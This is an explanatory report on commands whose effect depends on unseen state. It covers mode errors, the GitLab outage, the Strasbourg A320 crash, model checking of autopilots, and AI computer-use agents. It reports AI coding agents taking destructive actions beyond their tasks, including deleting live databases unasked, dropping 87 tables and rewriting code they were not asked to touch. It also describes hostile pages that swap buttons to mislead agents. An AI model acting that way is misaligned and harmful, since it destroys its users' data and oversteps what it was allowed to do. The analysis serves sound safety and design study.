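# Actions whose effect depends on state the actor cannot see

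## What it means for an action to depend on unseen state

Many commands do different things in different circumstances, and whoever issues them often cannot see which circumstances hold. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer database. Orders and payments run on the live copy, and engineers try out changes on the test copy, which they empty and refill whenever they like. Both copies open in the same administration page, with the same "customers" table and the same "Delete" button. An engineer clicks the button, believing that she is in the test system. Her screen looks the same in either case, but the click deletes practice data if she is right and the company's customer records if the page is connected to the live system.

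Hidden state is a fact about the system or the world that changes what an action does and that the actor does not observe when acting. Researchers in several fields have encountered it separately. Human-factors researchers study mode errors, where a person gives an input that suits one setting of a machine while the machine is in another. In web security, the problem appears as clickjacking, where an attacker disguises what a click will do. In robotics and machine learning, the usual terms are "hidden state" and "perceptual aliasing". The problem now also affects people who have AI agents operate software for them, since an agent can issue a destructive command with nobody watching.

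An incident much like the delete example happened on January 31, 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes two database servers, a primary called db1 and a standby called db2. Copying between them had broken down, and the repair required an empty data directory on the standby. An engineer started deleting the directory, realized that the session was on the primary, and stopped the process a second or two later, but it had already deleted about 300 GB. The site was down for about 18 hours, and users permanently lost several hours of changes to roughly 5,000 projects. The same command would have been the correct next step on db2.

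### The formal picture

An actor takes an action a in a system whose state s includes everything about the system that matters to the outcome. The actor receives an observation o = O(s), which usually leaves out most of s. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate web browsers, adds the notation Bind(a, s) for the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s. In this report, a binding can also be an operation, so a key that types a letter in one mode and deletes a line in another has two bindings.

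An action depends on unseen state when there are two possible states, s₁ and s₂, for which

O(s₁) = O(s₂) and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

Here is the delete command written out that way, for an engineer whose job is to clear the test data.

| State s | What she sees, O(s) | Bind(Delete, s) | Right move |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: the page connects to the test system | "customers" table, "Delete" button | the test customers | click |
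| s₂: the page connects to the live system | "customers" table, "Delete" button | the live customers | do not click |

A policy that uses only the current observation is a function from o to an action. Both rows contain the same o, so the policy returns the same action in both, but clicking is wrong in the second row and not clicking is wrong in the first. Randomizing does not help, because a policy that clicks with probability p errs with probability 1 − p in the test system and p in the live one, and the two error rates always add up to 1. A more intelligent engineer would do no better from the same screen. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives the example of a robot on its way to a printer. It leaves the office and arrives in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. If it treats them as one place, it cannot behave optimally.

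A coin toss has some value for the robot. A robot that always turns left may circle one of the halls forever, while one that turns at random eventually reaches the printer. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) cites a proof that random policies of this kind can do arbitrarily better than fixed ones, and another that the best of them can still do arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory. A coin toss doesn't help when the action could delete the live customers, because there is no second try.

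Memory helps. An engineer who remembers typing in the test system's address ten minutes ago knows something the screen doesn't show, and *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning when parts of the world are out of view, treats some form of memory as necessary for choosing well. But memory can distinguish the two rows only if the observations leading up to them differed. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) states that a strategy must make the same decision whenever the whole sequence of observations is the same. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete observations.) An agent started inside an already open session has no earlier observations to use, so it has to look for the missing information.

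Dix and Runciman (1985), in *Abstract models of interactive systems*, worked out much of this for text editors. They imagined a user who returns from a tea break having forgotten what she typed. They call a display ambiguous if two different command histories can lead to it and the same further commands then have different effects. They did not want designers to remove all ambiguity. A system whose display always determined how it would respond to further commands could be "little more than a notice board", and a ban on hidden context would rule out the idea of a "current item", which many programs rely on. "Save", for example, is useful because it saves whichever document is open. Dix and Runciman wanted users to have a harmless way to resolve the ambiguity, such as scrolling to the end of a file and back, which changes the view but not the file. For the two databases, a command that prints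 the name of the connected server serves the same purpose.

The two-row table also has a counterpart in real software. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests "world models", AI models that predict what the next screen will look like after an action, on 800 pairs of situations in ordinary Android applications. Within each pair, the screen and the action are the same, but the hidden state differs, and so does the correct outcome. For example, the same "paste" produces different text because the clipboard held something else. The paper proves that any model given only the screen and the action has a minimum error, equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two true outcomes. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is above zero whenever they differ. For the delete command, if both systems are equally likely and the outcomes never coincide, the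 minimum error is exactly one bit, the information needed to tell whether the system is test or live.

In the experiments, the models failed to tell the pairs apart. Giving them the raw session history fixed only a limited share of the failures, while giving them the correct hidden state fixed most. Stating the relevant fact therefore helped much more than including evidence of it in the record. The researchers built the pairs deliberately, so the 800 cases don't show how often a user would encounter one.

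### How a computer-use agent observes, reasons and acts

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen or page structure and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. It works in a loop. First it observes the page through a screenshot, a text description, or both. The text usually comes from the DOM, the browser's structured representation of a web page, which scripts and some agents read and change. A language model then uses the observation and the task to choose an action, the surrounding software carries out that action on the live page, and the loop repeats. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model's reasoning can take seconds or longer, and the page can change during that time.

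Each observation leaves out a great deal. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand changes on a desktop, divides the state into five parts:

- the visible interface
- hidden application state, such as the clipboard and which window has the focus
- files and saved documents
- running processes
- the context of the task, including any safety constraints

A screenshot shows so little of an application's state that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. *ScreenSearch* (Solodko and Wagle, 2026) also identifies permissions, login status and pending events as state that a screenshot may not show. An agent that reads the DOM sees more, but application memory, network state and databases may still be hidden from it (*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, 2026). Some of the missing information is just further down the page, but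 *Chart the Invisible* (2026) found that when the correct target was out of sight, agents often clicked a wrong one that was visible instead of exploring.

Agents also differ in how they address a target. Some use screen coordinates, say 640 pixels across and 412 down, and the click hits whatever is on top at that point when it arrives. Others name an element in the DOM, such as the button with the identifier "delete-customers", and the browser finds that button wherever the layout has put it. When Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on pages whose layout shifted, the coordinate clicks landed on pop-ups and advertisements. Agents that named elements often avoided this, and if the element had disappeared, the action typically failed. That is much better than pressing an unknown button, because the agent gets an error. One of the ten, Midscene, was as fragile as the agents that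 work from screenshots. It reads the page structure but clicks by coordinates, so reading the structure is evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

For the two databases, however, an element address doesn't determine which database the action affects, because "delete-customers" exists on both pages. Coordinates pick out a button, the button sends a request, and the request goes to whichever database the page connects to. Naming the element fixes only which button is pressed. The same limit appeared in the browser tests when a price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was reasoning. The "Buy" button was still the right button, but pressing it now broke the user's spending limit.

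### Four causes, four remedies

Two states can look alike for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one is often useless against another.

Sometimes the interface never showed the difference. This is common with ambient state, the settings a command uses without naming them, such as the current directory, account or credential. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions a coding agent that was given a request about one database field and dropped 87 tables. A settings file pointed at the live database, and the tool had no check for this. (Madden works for Prisma, which makes database tools and was promoting a new version, but the account partly admits faults in Prisma's own older versions.) The remedy is to show the missing fact or make the command name it. GitLab's list of repairs included changing the command prompt on all its servers so that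 engineers could tell more easily which one they were on. But an exact name may not be a readable one. At the hosting company Railway, the command to delete a storage volume identified it by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", which matches exactly one volume but doesn't show whether a business is running on it.

In other cases the actor sees the state correctly, but it changes before the actor acts. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the article link that the agent has already decided to click. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of agent failures, describes a slower version in which somebody renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps writing queries with the old names. Engineers call this fault TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Clearer labels don't prevent it, because the label was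 correct when the actor read it, so the actor has to check again as close to the action as possible.

If someone has falsified the display, checking again doesn't help, because the actor sees the same false information. The remedy is to secure the display, so that what the actor sees comes from a source the attacker cannot alter. The two causes can combine. In one of the browser tests, a hostile page shows a "Continue Reading" button, waits until the agent has chosen it, and then moves a "Subscribe Now" button into the same spot. Rechecking catches this trick because what the page displayed was accurate at some point, but it would not catch a page that was false from the start.

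The last cause is an ambiguous instruction. A manager writes "delete the old customer table", but there are two old customer tables. The engineer can see both, correctly labeled, and knows what each click would do. She lacks the referent, the object or outcome that the instruction is meant to pick out. She can't find it by inspecting the database, so she has to ask. Asking works badly for the other causes, because a manager who also believes that the page shows the test system will answer "yes, delete it" whether or not it does.

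### Wrong targets, wrong goals and clumsy execution

A wrong-target action is one whose binding when it takes effect differs from the one the actor intended. GitLab's accident is a clear case, because the plan was sensible and the command was correct, but it ran on the wrong server. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records a similar case from 2026. A developer reported that a coding agent, while repairing the structure of a personal project's database, had entered the live database's address in a field meant for a disposable "shadow" database. Madden explains that the tool that uses this field wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without confirmation, so this mistake erases the live data.

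Agents do plenty of damage without mistaking their target. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes an agent that has the right backup but a bad plan, and drops the backup before it has finished copying the data. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, asked for a couple of bug fixes and got large parts of the application rewritten. Seeing more of the hidden state would probably have changed little in either case.

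Clumsy execution is also different. The actor chooses the right action but issues another one by mistyping a name or clicking a few pixels to the side. This may well delete the wrong thing, but a larger button or a steadier hand would prevent it.

A real incident can involve both a bad plan and a wrong target. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and kept the database on Railway's servers. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, in which nobody had told the agent to delete anything and it chose deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. That is a bad plan. heise's *AI agent deletes data* quotes the agent's later explanation, which described a guess that the deletion would affect only the staging (test) system and added "I didn't verify." If that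 explanation is accurate, the agent also had the wrong target. This second diagnosis is less certain, because an explanation that a language model produces after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action. If both diagnoses are right, a clear "LIVE" label on the volume might have saved the customers' data, but the agent would still have been about to delete a test volume that nobody had asked it to touch.

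## How to find the actions whose effect changes with unseen state

GitLab's engineers changed their command prompts after the deletion ran on the wrong server. A five-step audit looks for actions like this, whose effect depends on unseen state, before they cause an accident.

1. List the inputs: every button, key, command and API call.
2. List the state variables that could alter what any of these inputs does. Ambient settings such as the account or the current directory belong here, and so do the current selection, the clipboard, and anything that other people or programs can change.
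3. Fill in an effect table, with a row for each input and a column for each state. Each cell records what the input does in that state.
4. Mark the variables that the system doesn't show where the user is looking when she gives the input.
5. Mark the transitions that the system makes without a command from the user.

Steps 2 and 3 search for two states in which the same action has different bindings. Step 4 tests whether those states look alike to the person acting, which is the other half of the formal definition. Step 5 is included because a user who has set a mode herself can remember it even if the screen doesn't show it, but her memory is wrong once the system has changed the mode on its own.

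The table can get large. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, so someone working by hand has to choose the few variables that plausibly matter to each input. A program can search many more combinations, but it needs a precise description of the system.

### Modes, and right actions on wrong objects

The research behind this procedure began with everyday mistakes. In 1981 the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman published a classification of action slips, in which people do something other than what they intended. His 1983 paper, *Design Rules Based on Analysis of Human Error*, applied the analysis to computer system design. Mode errors are one kind of slip. Another is the description error, in which a person performs the right action on the wrong object because her intention didn't specify the object precisely enough. For instance, someone facing a row of identical switches may flip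 the wrong one in the correct direction.

An effect table will not reveal a description error. Each switch in the row of switches does the same thing every time, so its cells in the table are all the same. The auditor needs to look separately for things a user could mistake for each other, such as neighboring buttons, browser tabs and similarly named servers. The two kinds of error can overlap. The GitLab engineer's mistake could be described as using the wrong one of two similar servers, or as running a delete command whose effect depended on which server the session was on.

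Designers disagree about what a mode is. Larry Tesler, who developed modeless word processing at Xerox PARC, defined a mode as a lasting state of the interface that isn't tied to any one object and does nothing except determine how the user's input is interpreted. Jef Raskin, in *The Humane Interface* (2000), made the definition depend on the user as well. For Raskin, an interface is modal for a given gesture if the gesture can produce different responses depending on the current state and that state is not the user's "locus of attention".

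Caps Lock is a mode by Tesler's definition whenever it is on. By Raskin's definition, the interface is not modal for someone who has just pressed the key to type a heading and still has it in mind. It becomes modal if she answers the phone, forgets about the key and resumes typing, although nothing in the machine has changed.

An auditor can apply Tesler's definition by reading the program, but applying Raskin's requires knowing what users attend to. The audit needs both kinds of information, so in step 4 the auditor checks what appears where the user is looking, not just whether the state appears somewhere. Tesler's definition is too narrow for step 2. The address of the connected database affects both what the engineer's clicks do and which records she sees, so it isn't strictly a mode under that definition, but leaving it off the list would defeat the purpose of the audit.

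### Two meanings of "33"

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examines the autopilot control that the captain used to start the descent, and that control is a good one to practice the audit on.

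The pilot set the autopilot's descent as a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode, or as a slope in degrees in flight path angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and number window. A separate button in the middle of the panel switched between them and also changed the horizontal reference, which was heading in vertical speed mode and track in flight path angle mode. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so 3,300 appeared as "33", while a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3".

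Here is an effect table for part of the panel.

| Input | Effect in vertical speed mode | Effect in flight path angle mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dial the digits 3 and 3, then start the descent | descends at 3,300 feet per minute | descends at 3.3 degrees, about 800 feet per minute at approach speed |
| Turn the knob one click | changes the rate by 100 feet per minute | changes the slope by 0.1 degrees |
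| Press the mode button | switches to flight path angle | switches to vertical speed |
| Press the altitude units button | shows altitude in meters | shows altitude in meters |

The first row is the dangerous one, because the same digits make the aircraft descend about four times as fast in one mode as in the other. The second row shows a milder dependence. At approach speed, one click changes the slope by more than 0.3 degrees in vertical speed mode, three times as much as in the other mode. The two cells in the last row agree, so that button's own effect does not depend on the mode.

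Step 4 is harder because the panel and the main flight display both showed the mode, so an auditor who asked only whether it was displayed would have answered yes for each. The panel's window had a mode label, but its letters were about a third of the height of the digits, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. Airbus intended pilots to confirm their selections on the main flight display instead. That display drew a box around a newly changed mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look within about two degrees of the letters to read them. It also showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected vertical value.

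Another instrument showed the actual rate of descent. Its needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute. At faster rates, the display turned amber and gave the rate as two digits, again in hundreds. Once the descent had settled at 3,300 feet per minute, those digits would also have been "33". A captain who had the briefed angle of 3.3 in mind could have glanced at the display and found the number familiar, even though it showed that he was mistaken.

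### How certain the explanation is

The aircraft began its descent at the correct distance from the airport, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. It hit the mountain roughly a minute later. Both pilots had been busy lining up horizontally after the controller's directions brought them in at an awkward angle. The investigators concluded the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode throughout.

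The Commission of Investigation was much less sure what the crew believed. It could not identify any scenario with certainty, but it rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain thought that the autopilot was in flight path angle mode and dialed in the 3.3 degrees he had announced in his briefing. He had either forgotten to change the mode or pressed the wrong button. In the other, he knew that vertical speed mode was active but set "33" mechanically, because he remembered that number. The Commission couldn't rule out an equipment fault, which its analysis called "not very probable" and its conclusions "very improbable". *Airbus A320-111*, a later account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports that the investigation found the mode mistake "highly probable", which is stronger than the original wording.

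The investigators also said they could not show that the cockpit layout directly caused the crash. The aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground, and the pilots skipped height checks that would have exposed the error. So the accident is good evidence that the control could produce a deadly descent from an ordinary-looking number, but weaker evidence about why it did so that night.

The two probable explanations have different implications for design. The captain made a mode error only if he was wrong about the mode. In that case a larger mode label might have helped him, but under the other explanation he already knew the mode. A window reading "3300" would have given him a chance to notice the mistake in either case. The Commission of Investigation recommended unambiguous units in the window and a display of the selected vertical value on the main screen. According to the FAA,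 the window later gained the two extra zeros.

The wrong-button variant combines both of Norman's errors. The altitude units button was identical to the mode button and sat right beside the knob, so a pilot could press it and believe he had changed the mode. This description error would have left the autopilot in vertical speed mode, setting up a mode error when he dialed the angle. The last row of the table correctly lists the button as harmless, but the auditor still has to note what it looks like and where it is.

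In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches using the flight path angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter deliberately switched to vertical speed mode. Ten of the twelve failed to notice the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. Because the experimenter caused the mismatch, the study doesn't measure how often pilots choose the wrong mode themselves. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the Strasbourg crew's failure to catch the descent was fairly ordinary.

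### Where to find evidence for the table

Much of the evidence about the Strasbourg control existed before the crash. Instructors had seen a fairly high rate of mode confusion during training. At least two very similar incidents had occurred in other countries, but neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities knew of them. One airline had forbidden its crews to use flight path angle mode because it didn't want to invest in the extra training it thought necessary. The investigators estimated that errors of this kind, which crews didn't notice for some time, occurred about once in 100,000 flying hours, so a small group of test pilots is unlikely to encounter one.

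An auditor should therefore collect near misses as well as accidents, including mistakes that users noticed and corrected. People don't always report these. The Commission of Investigation pointed out that French rules gave pilots who reported their own errors no guarantee against discipline or dismissal. It judged only one source detailed enough for a proper analysis, an airline's automatic review of flight recordings, which the airline did not share. For software, the nearest equivalent is a log of commands that users issued and then quickly reversed. Such a log misses errors that nobody noticed, but it doesn't depend on users reporting their own mistakes.

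The choice of auditor also matters. The A320's certification relied almost entirely on the first impressions of test pilots and official pilots. The investigators objected that such pilots know the aircraft more thoroughly than airline crews do and tend to make partly different errors. The same objection applies to developers who audit their own interface. They can complete the first three steps better than anyone, since they know what the program does, but they are poor judges of step 4 because they already know where to look.

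The Commission of Investigation records that within a month of the crash, the French civil aviation authority had warned airlines about the risk of confusing the two modes and asked them to check their procedures, manuals and crews' knowledge. The warning was sensible, but a pilot who knows about the risk can still confuse the modes under pressure.

### Changes that nobody commanded

In a text editor, the mode usually changes because the user changed it. An autopilot may also change modes when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or speed. On the Strasbourg approach, the A320's autopilot would have switched from vertical speed mode to another mode if the aircraft had exceeded the speed limit for its flaps by four knots, but the aircraft did not reach that speed.

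*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) collects studies of how pilots work with flight computers. It argues that researchers needed to revise the idea of mode error for these machines. A pilot who supervises automation has to know what it is doing now and what it will do next, which Sarter and Woods called mode awareness. One of the collected papers is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", the complaint of someone who has lost this awareness. Sarter and Woods later ran a full-mission simulation on the A320 and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred, even though it was then among the most advanced automated airliners.

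A case from a NASA simulator study shows how such a surprise develops. The participants were 22 airline crews, who used simulators of two airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88, to fly realistic missions lasting two hours. The NASA researcher Everett Palmer described several cases in which the aircraft missed its assigned altitude. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyzes one of these cases by computer.

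The MD-88's autopilot can climb at a set vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed. On its own, either mode would continue the climb indefinitely. To stop at an assigned altitude, the pilot arms a function called altitude capture. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a leveling-off mode, which disarms capture. If the pilot leaves the controls alone, the aircraft levels off correctly. If the pilot selects a climbing mode during the leveling-off, the autopilot resumes the climb and won't stop at the assigned altitude, because capture is no longer armed.

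In the simulator, air traffic control cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pushed the button for the airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot started leveling off and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

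The captain's explanation was mistaken, because capture had armed and then disarmed itself. An effect table would show that setting a new vertical speed gives a climb that stops at 5,000 feet if capture is armed and continues past it if not. The cockpit also displayed the variable, in a small window that changed from "ALT" to blank when capture disarmed. But nobody can read a blank window and cancel a hand movement in a tenth of a second. Step 5 exposes this danger by marking that the variable can change just as the pilot acts.

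### Comparing the machine with what its user expects

Rushby's method turns the last part of the audit into a search that a computer can complete. It describes the machine and the user's simpler picture of it, the mental model, as two sets of rules. A program then runs both through the same events and looks for a point where they disagree. This is a form of model checking, in which software explores every state that a formal description allows. A test pilot can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events.

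For the MD-88, the description of the machine needs only two variables: the current mode (vertical speed, airspeed, leveling off or altitude hold) and whether capture is armed. The pilot can select a mode or switch capture on and off. Two other events happen without a command: the aircraft nears the assigned altitude, and it reaches that altitude.

Rushby gave the pilot's mental model a single variable, whether she expects the aircraft to stop at the assigned altitude. Pressing the capture button switches this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude ends it. Nearing the altitude doesn't change it, because a pilot could reasonably regard leveling off as a detail of how capture works. This simplification is harmless as long as the aircraft does what she expects.

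The next step is to write down what agreement means. The real autopilot will stop the climb if capture is armed or if it is already leveling off, so the condition is

pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed OR mode is leveling off).

Both sides must be true or both false. A program called Murφ applies the rules in different orders until it has visited every reachable state or found one that breaks the condition. It stopped after three events on the original design.

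| Event | Mode afterwards | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a stop? | Will the climb stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | leveling off | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes | **no** |

This is a simplified version of the simulator incident. In the third row the machine has already disarmed capture, but the leveling-off mode will still stop the climb, so the pilot's expectation is correct until her next input makes it wrong. The search took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

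Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault, and took three changes. Leveson and Palmer, who had examined the same case by hand, suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby made that change and repeated the search, and Murφ found a new mismatch: pressing "altitude hold" partway up now canceled capture, while the pilot still expected capture to work later. He changed the rule so that holding an altitude only suspended capture. The next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during leveling-off would think this had canceled it, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, and Murφ then checked all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

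The hand analysis had not reported the altitude hold problem, although Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might interfere with other goals. A repair to one row of the table can easily break another, so an auditor should redo the table after every design change.

The method can also include the display. Rushby added a rule that reverses the pilot's expectation at arbitrary moments, to represent someone who misremembers the mode. The repaired autopilot now had a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every input. Rushby required agreement only after the pilot's own actions, since she needs to predict what those will do. The search again found no errors. This result is useful for assessing the design, but the model assumes that the pilot always reads the light and has time to do so, and the captain in the simulator had a tenth of a second.

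### What an audit can miss

A finding of "no errors" covers only the variables in the model. Rushby left out the dial settings, and wrote that he had no idea whether his description accurately represented the real autopilots, since he wanted only to explain the method. His model also leaves out some physical constraints, so it permits impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. These can cause false alarms but can't hide the kind of mismatch he was looking for. Leaving out a variable that changes an action's effect can hide a mismatch, because the search then treats two different states as the same.

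A model of the A320 at the same level of detail would include the two descent modes but not the digits in the window or the look-alike button. It might well reveal the mistake of the captain who was wrong about the mode, but it could not represent the mistake of the captain who knew the mode and dialed "33" from memory. Software audits have the same weakness. When the coding agent that Madden mentions dropped 87 tables, the decisive variable was an address in a settings file, which an auditor who had listed only the buttons and menus would have missed. Comparing the list of variables with past incidents helps, but no procedure can guarantee that the list is complete.

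The auditor needs separate evidence for the mental model, because it can't be observed directly and it differs between users. Interviews and observation show what particular people believe, while a training manual describes what users ought to believe. The search will miss surprises that real users experience if the auditor overestimates what they know, and will report many that they don't experience if the auditor underestimates it.

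Rushby accepted a plausible mental model. That is reasonable for finding design faults, because a mismatch between the machine's behavior and what a sensible user might believe is worth examining even if nobody has shown that users believe it. A plausible model is not enough to predict how often users will make mistakes. Rushby also cites work by Javaux and Polson suggesting that people unconsciously drop rarely used details from their mental models, and he proposes simplifying the model taken from the manual in the same way before checking it against the machine.

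A user's mental model also changes with experience. The Strasbourg captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The Commission of Investigation cites an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours to form a clear idea of what they do and do not know about an aircraft of that generation. An audit based on an expert's mental model could therefore miss effects that would surprise someone in their first months of use.

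A person with a perfect mental model can still fail to notice or remember something under pressure, and Rushby's method does not attempt to represent this. The Strasbourg captain may have understood exactly what the mode button did and still not pressed it while he was busy with the turn. For an AI agent, part of this is easier to check, because the surrounding software can record which screenshot or page text the model received before it acted. The auditor can search that record for each variable in the table. Only tests of the agent's behavior can show whether it took account of what it received.

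## How to remove the dependence or make the state visible

The strongest fix for an action whose effect depends on unseen state is to make it do the same thing in every state. If that isn't possible, a designer can make the user physically hold the mode on, require the command to name its target, or display the state. These options get weaker in roughly that order, because each relies more than the last on someone noticing or remembering something.

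Removing a mode usually means adding controls. Separate knobs for vertical speed and flight path angle on the A320's autopilot panel would have prevented "33" from having two meanings, but a pilot could then have reached for the wrong knob, which Norman calls a description error. In *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) point out that software keeps gaining functions while the number of basic user actions stays about the same, so the same actions have to serve more functions. They found modes even in the "modeless" Macintosh of the time, where typing usually did little when nothing was selected but could rename a selected file.

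### Modes that last only while the user holds them

Unlike Caps Lock, Shift stops working as soon as the user releases it. Raskin calls a mode like this, which lasts only while the user keeps it going, a "quasimode". The user is unlikely to forget the mode while her muscles are maintaining it. Sellen and colleagues tested this idea with a piano pedal years before Raskin's book appeared.

The experiment used a cut-down version of vi, a text editor known for mode errors. In vi, the keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in one mode and type letters in the other. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve people who had never used it worked through a text, typing "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalized words. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and they had to turn to it and click on a number, so they might have forgotten the editor's mode by the time they returned. Everyone did the task in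 four ways. They either pressed "i" to start typing and Escape to stop, or held down a pedal while typing. With each method, the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink during typing.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors significantly, but the pedal had the larger effect. The method of switching accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in error counts, and the screen color for 4 to 5%. People also resumed editing faster after an interruption when they had the pedal, which suggests they spent less time working out the mode. The screen color did not affect this delay. Among the experienced users, the pink screen reduced errors when they switched modes with the keyboard, but not when they used the pedal.

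The size of each effect depends partly on the versions tested, and Sellen and colleagues concede that a flashing screen might have been harder to miss. But few programs signal a mode as strongly as turning the whole screen pink does, so a small change in the cursor would probably have less effect.

A second experiment tested whether the benefit came from using the foot or from holding the pedal down. Fifteen experienced vi users tried the keyboard, the held pedal and a latching pedal, which started typing mode at one press and ended it at the next. The held pedal produced significantly fewer mode errors than either alternative. On the stricter count, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard, so the benefit came from holding the pedal down. The held pedal did cause 18 timing slips, in which a keystroke and the pedal were out of step by less than a fifth of a second.

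The experienced users often pressed Escape extra times to be sure of the mode, and the stricter count left these presses out. The habit is sensible because Escape puts vi in navigation mode whichever mode it was in before. Users could not take the same precaution with the latching pedal, since an extra press would have switched the mode. Likewise, a user in doubt can safely repeat the software command "turn maintenance mode on", but not "toggle maintenance mode". Where a mode has to stay, a designer can at least provide an input that always leads to the same state.

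Holding works best for short, frequent tasks. It would be tiring during a long aircraft descent, and a single pedal can't easily distinguish more than two modes.

### A robot that changes modes for its user

The JACO is a robotic arm for people with limited use of their own arms. Its hand can move in three directions, rotate in three, and open and close, but its joystick can control only three of these seven motions at a time. The user has to switch between modes, so the same push moves the whole hand in one mode and turns the wrist in another.

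For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used the robot arm every day. Four lights on the joystick showed the mode, but the users still found it hard to remember which one they were in. They also said that simple tasks such as eating took too many movements, and they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. The researchers then had six able-bodied people use a similar arm to dial a phone, pour water and open a jar. Changing modes took 17.4% of their time, and they did not get significantly faster at it over half an hour, though they switched more than 100 times on average.

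Having the robot switch modes automatically might save the user effort. The researchers tested this with a much simpler task, in which thirteen people steered a dot around obstacles on a screen. The arrow keys moved the dot vertically in one mode and horizontally in the other. A program calculated which mode would get the dot to the goal fastest from each position. In one version, the program switched to that mode whenever the dot entered a new region, and the user could switch back. In another, it returned to the fastest mode after every move.

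People significantly preferred both kinds of help to switching by themselves, but they did not finish faster. The experimenters hadn't told them in which trials the program would switch, and many were visibly startled the first time it did. Most soon adjusted, and some changed their routes to get more help from the program.

Automatic switching adds hidden state. The mode depends on invisible boundaries as well as the user's commands, so she cannot rely on remembering what she last selected. Surprises did little harm here because a wrong keypress moved a dot one step, but a wrong movement of a real robot arm could tip over a glass. The program also knew the goal in advance, which a robot in someone's kitchen often would not. In an earlier test without automatic switching, people were in the mode the program would have chosen only 73% of the time on a map with two sensible routes, compared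 with more than 90% on the other two maps.

Herlant and colleagues measured preference and speed but not mode errors, so their results don't show whether automatic switching prevents them. They also suggest a design in which one button selects the mode the robot predicts will come next. The mode would change only when the user pressed the button, but she would still have to guess which mode she would get.

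### Commands that leave part of their target unsaid

Ambient state does to a typed command what a mode does to a keypress. The documentation for the command-line tool of Railway, the hosting company that held PocketOS's data, gives this example for deleting a storage volume:

`railway volume delete --volume my-volume`

The command names a volume but no account, project or environment (such as the live system or a test copy), so the tool has to get these from somewhere else. Under Railway's setup instructions, a user can log in once or store a credential in a terminal variable. Agent Skills' *Use Railway*, a guide for coding agents, lists the current directory and "local linking", which ties a directory to a project, among the local settings the tool uses. The same command can therefore refer to different volumes in two terminal windows.

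A fuller version, in invented syntax, would be:

`delete-volume --account acme --project bookings --environment staging --volume my-volume`

| What the service needs to know | Source in the short command | Value in the full command |
|---|---|---|
| Account | saved login or terminal variable | acme |
| Project | link for the current directory | bookings |
| Environment | link for the current directory | staging |
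| Volume | the command itself | my-volume |

The full command refers to the same volume from any directory. Unlike the short command, it also shows the service which system the engineer believes she is working on. If she writes "staging" because she believes she is working on the test copy, but her credential or the volume belongs to the live system, the service can refuse the command.

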